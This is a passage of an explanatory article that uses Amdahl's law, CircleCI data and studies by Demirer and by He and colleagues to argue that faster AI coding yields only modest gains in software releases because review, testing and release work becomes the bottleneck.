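Suppose a new feature takes 100 hours of work, of which 30 go into writing code and 70 into deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and releasing it. Dubach (2026), in a blog post, puts the share for coding at 25 to 35%, though it will differ between companies. If coding becomes s times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job becomes

1 / (0.70 + 0.30 / s)

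times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| | Coding | Everything else | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 hours | 70 hours | 100 hours | 1.00× |
| Coding twice as fast | 15 hours | 70 hours | 85 hours | 1.18× |
| Coding ten times as fast | 3 hours | 70 hours | 73 hours | 1.37× |
| Coding takes no time | 0 hours | 70 hours | 70 hours | 1.43× |

Most of the time AI can save comes from the first improvements in coding speed. Making coding instant rather than ten times as fast saves only three more hours. Even if coding took no time, the company would have to cut the other work from 70 hours to 50 to halve the total. And if AI doubles coding speed but its code takes 15 more hours to review, the company saves no time. As with GDPval's review time, a better model can't remove the work that people still have to do afterwards.

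The limit can be tighter when different people do each stage. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check 12. If AI doubles its output to 20, the team can still merge only 12, a rise of 20%, and the queue grows by eight changes each week. Data from CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, fit this pattern. The technology publisher O'Reilly reports that in these data test activity rose by 59%, while the amount of code reaching the main copy of the program fell by 7% for the median team. CircleCI sells testing tools, and its figures don't show that AI caused the change.

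Demirer and colleagues describe the effect with a formula that applies at each stage in turn. If G is the factor by which output rises at one stage, and people put the same effort into the next stage as before, output there rises by a factor of

(0.75 × G⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The two constants, 0.75 and the exponent −3, were chosen to fit the results for autocomplete. The exponent is negative because extra code is a poor substitute for the work of checking and assembling it. With autocomplete, lines of code grew by a factor of 3.28, and the formula gives rises of 54% for files, 30% for commits and 9% for releases. The measured rises were 51%, 36% and 10%.

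According to the formula, a tool that could write unlimited code but did nothing else would raise releases by only about 9%. Tripling the amount of code would achieve nearly all of that increase. The formula has two constants fitted to five results, so it is weak evidence for an exact limit, but it explains why huge increases in code have had such small effects on releases.

The formula predicts a 20% rise in pull requests with supervised agents, but the measured rise was 65%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' help with later stages, such as summarising changes for reviewers. A modest improvement in reviewing or releasing could therefore be worth more than a large one in writing code.

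### Time to reorganise

One reply is that companies have only just begun to adapt, so the 30% rise in releases reflects how they use AI before changing how they review, test and release software. He and colleagues point out that the computers firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only once firms had also reorganised their work and trained their staff.

The company that He and colleagues studied provides some support for this. Output barely changed when the order came, rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and took ten months to double. During those months, the company rebuilt its review process, and managers who had written little code began to contribute more. Developers' output also grew with their cumulative use of AI.

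But the average gain hardly grew after the first month. It was 1.32 times after three months, 1.27 after six and 1.41 after nine. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, which could mean either that practice helps or that productive people use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones, and the 12% rise could be due to chance. A company with mostly old code may therefore wait longer for gains, or gain less.

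Better models could also explain gains that grow over time. Demirer and colleagues found that, among developers who adopted Claude Code as soon as it came out, the rise in commits was largest after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The gain from autocomplete did not grow during a period when its model stayed the same. A study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after new models came out, but by then so few developers worked without AI that the comparison could easily have missed a gain.

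Demirer and colleagues expect that the gap between coding and releases may narrow as AI takes over more of the later stages, whether the cause is practice or better models. The number of apps people have time for will grow more slowly, if at all.

Reorganising can also remove useful checks. Reverts and quick bug fixes reveal some defects, but not code that nobody understands well enough to change a year later. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review, and how closely, alongside any target for output.
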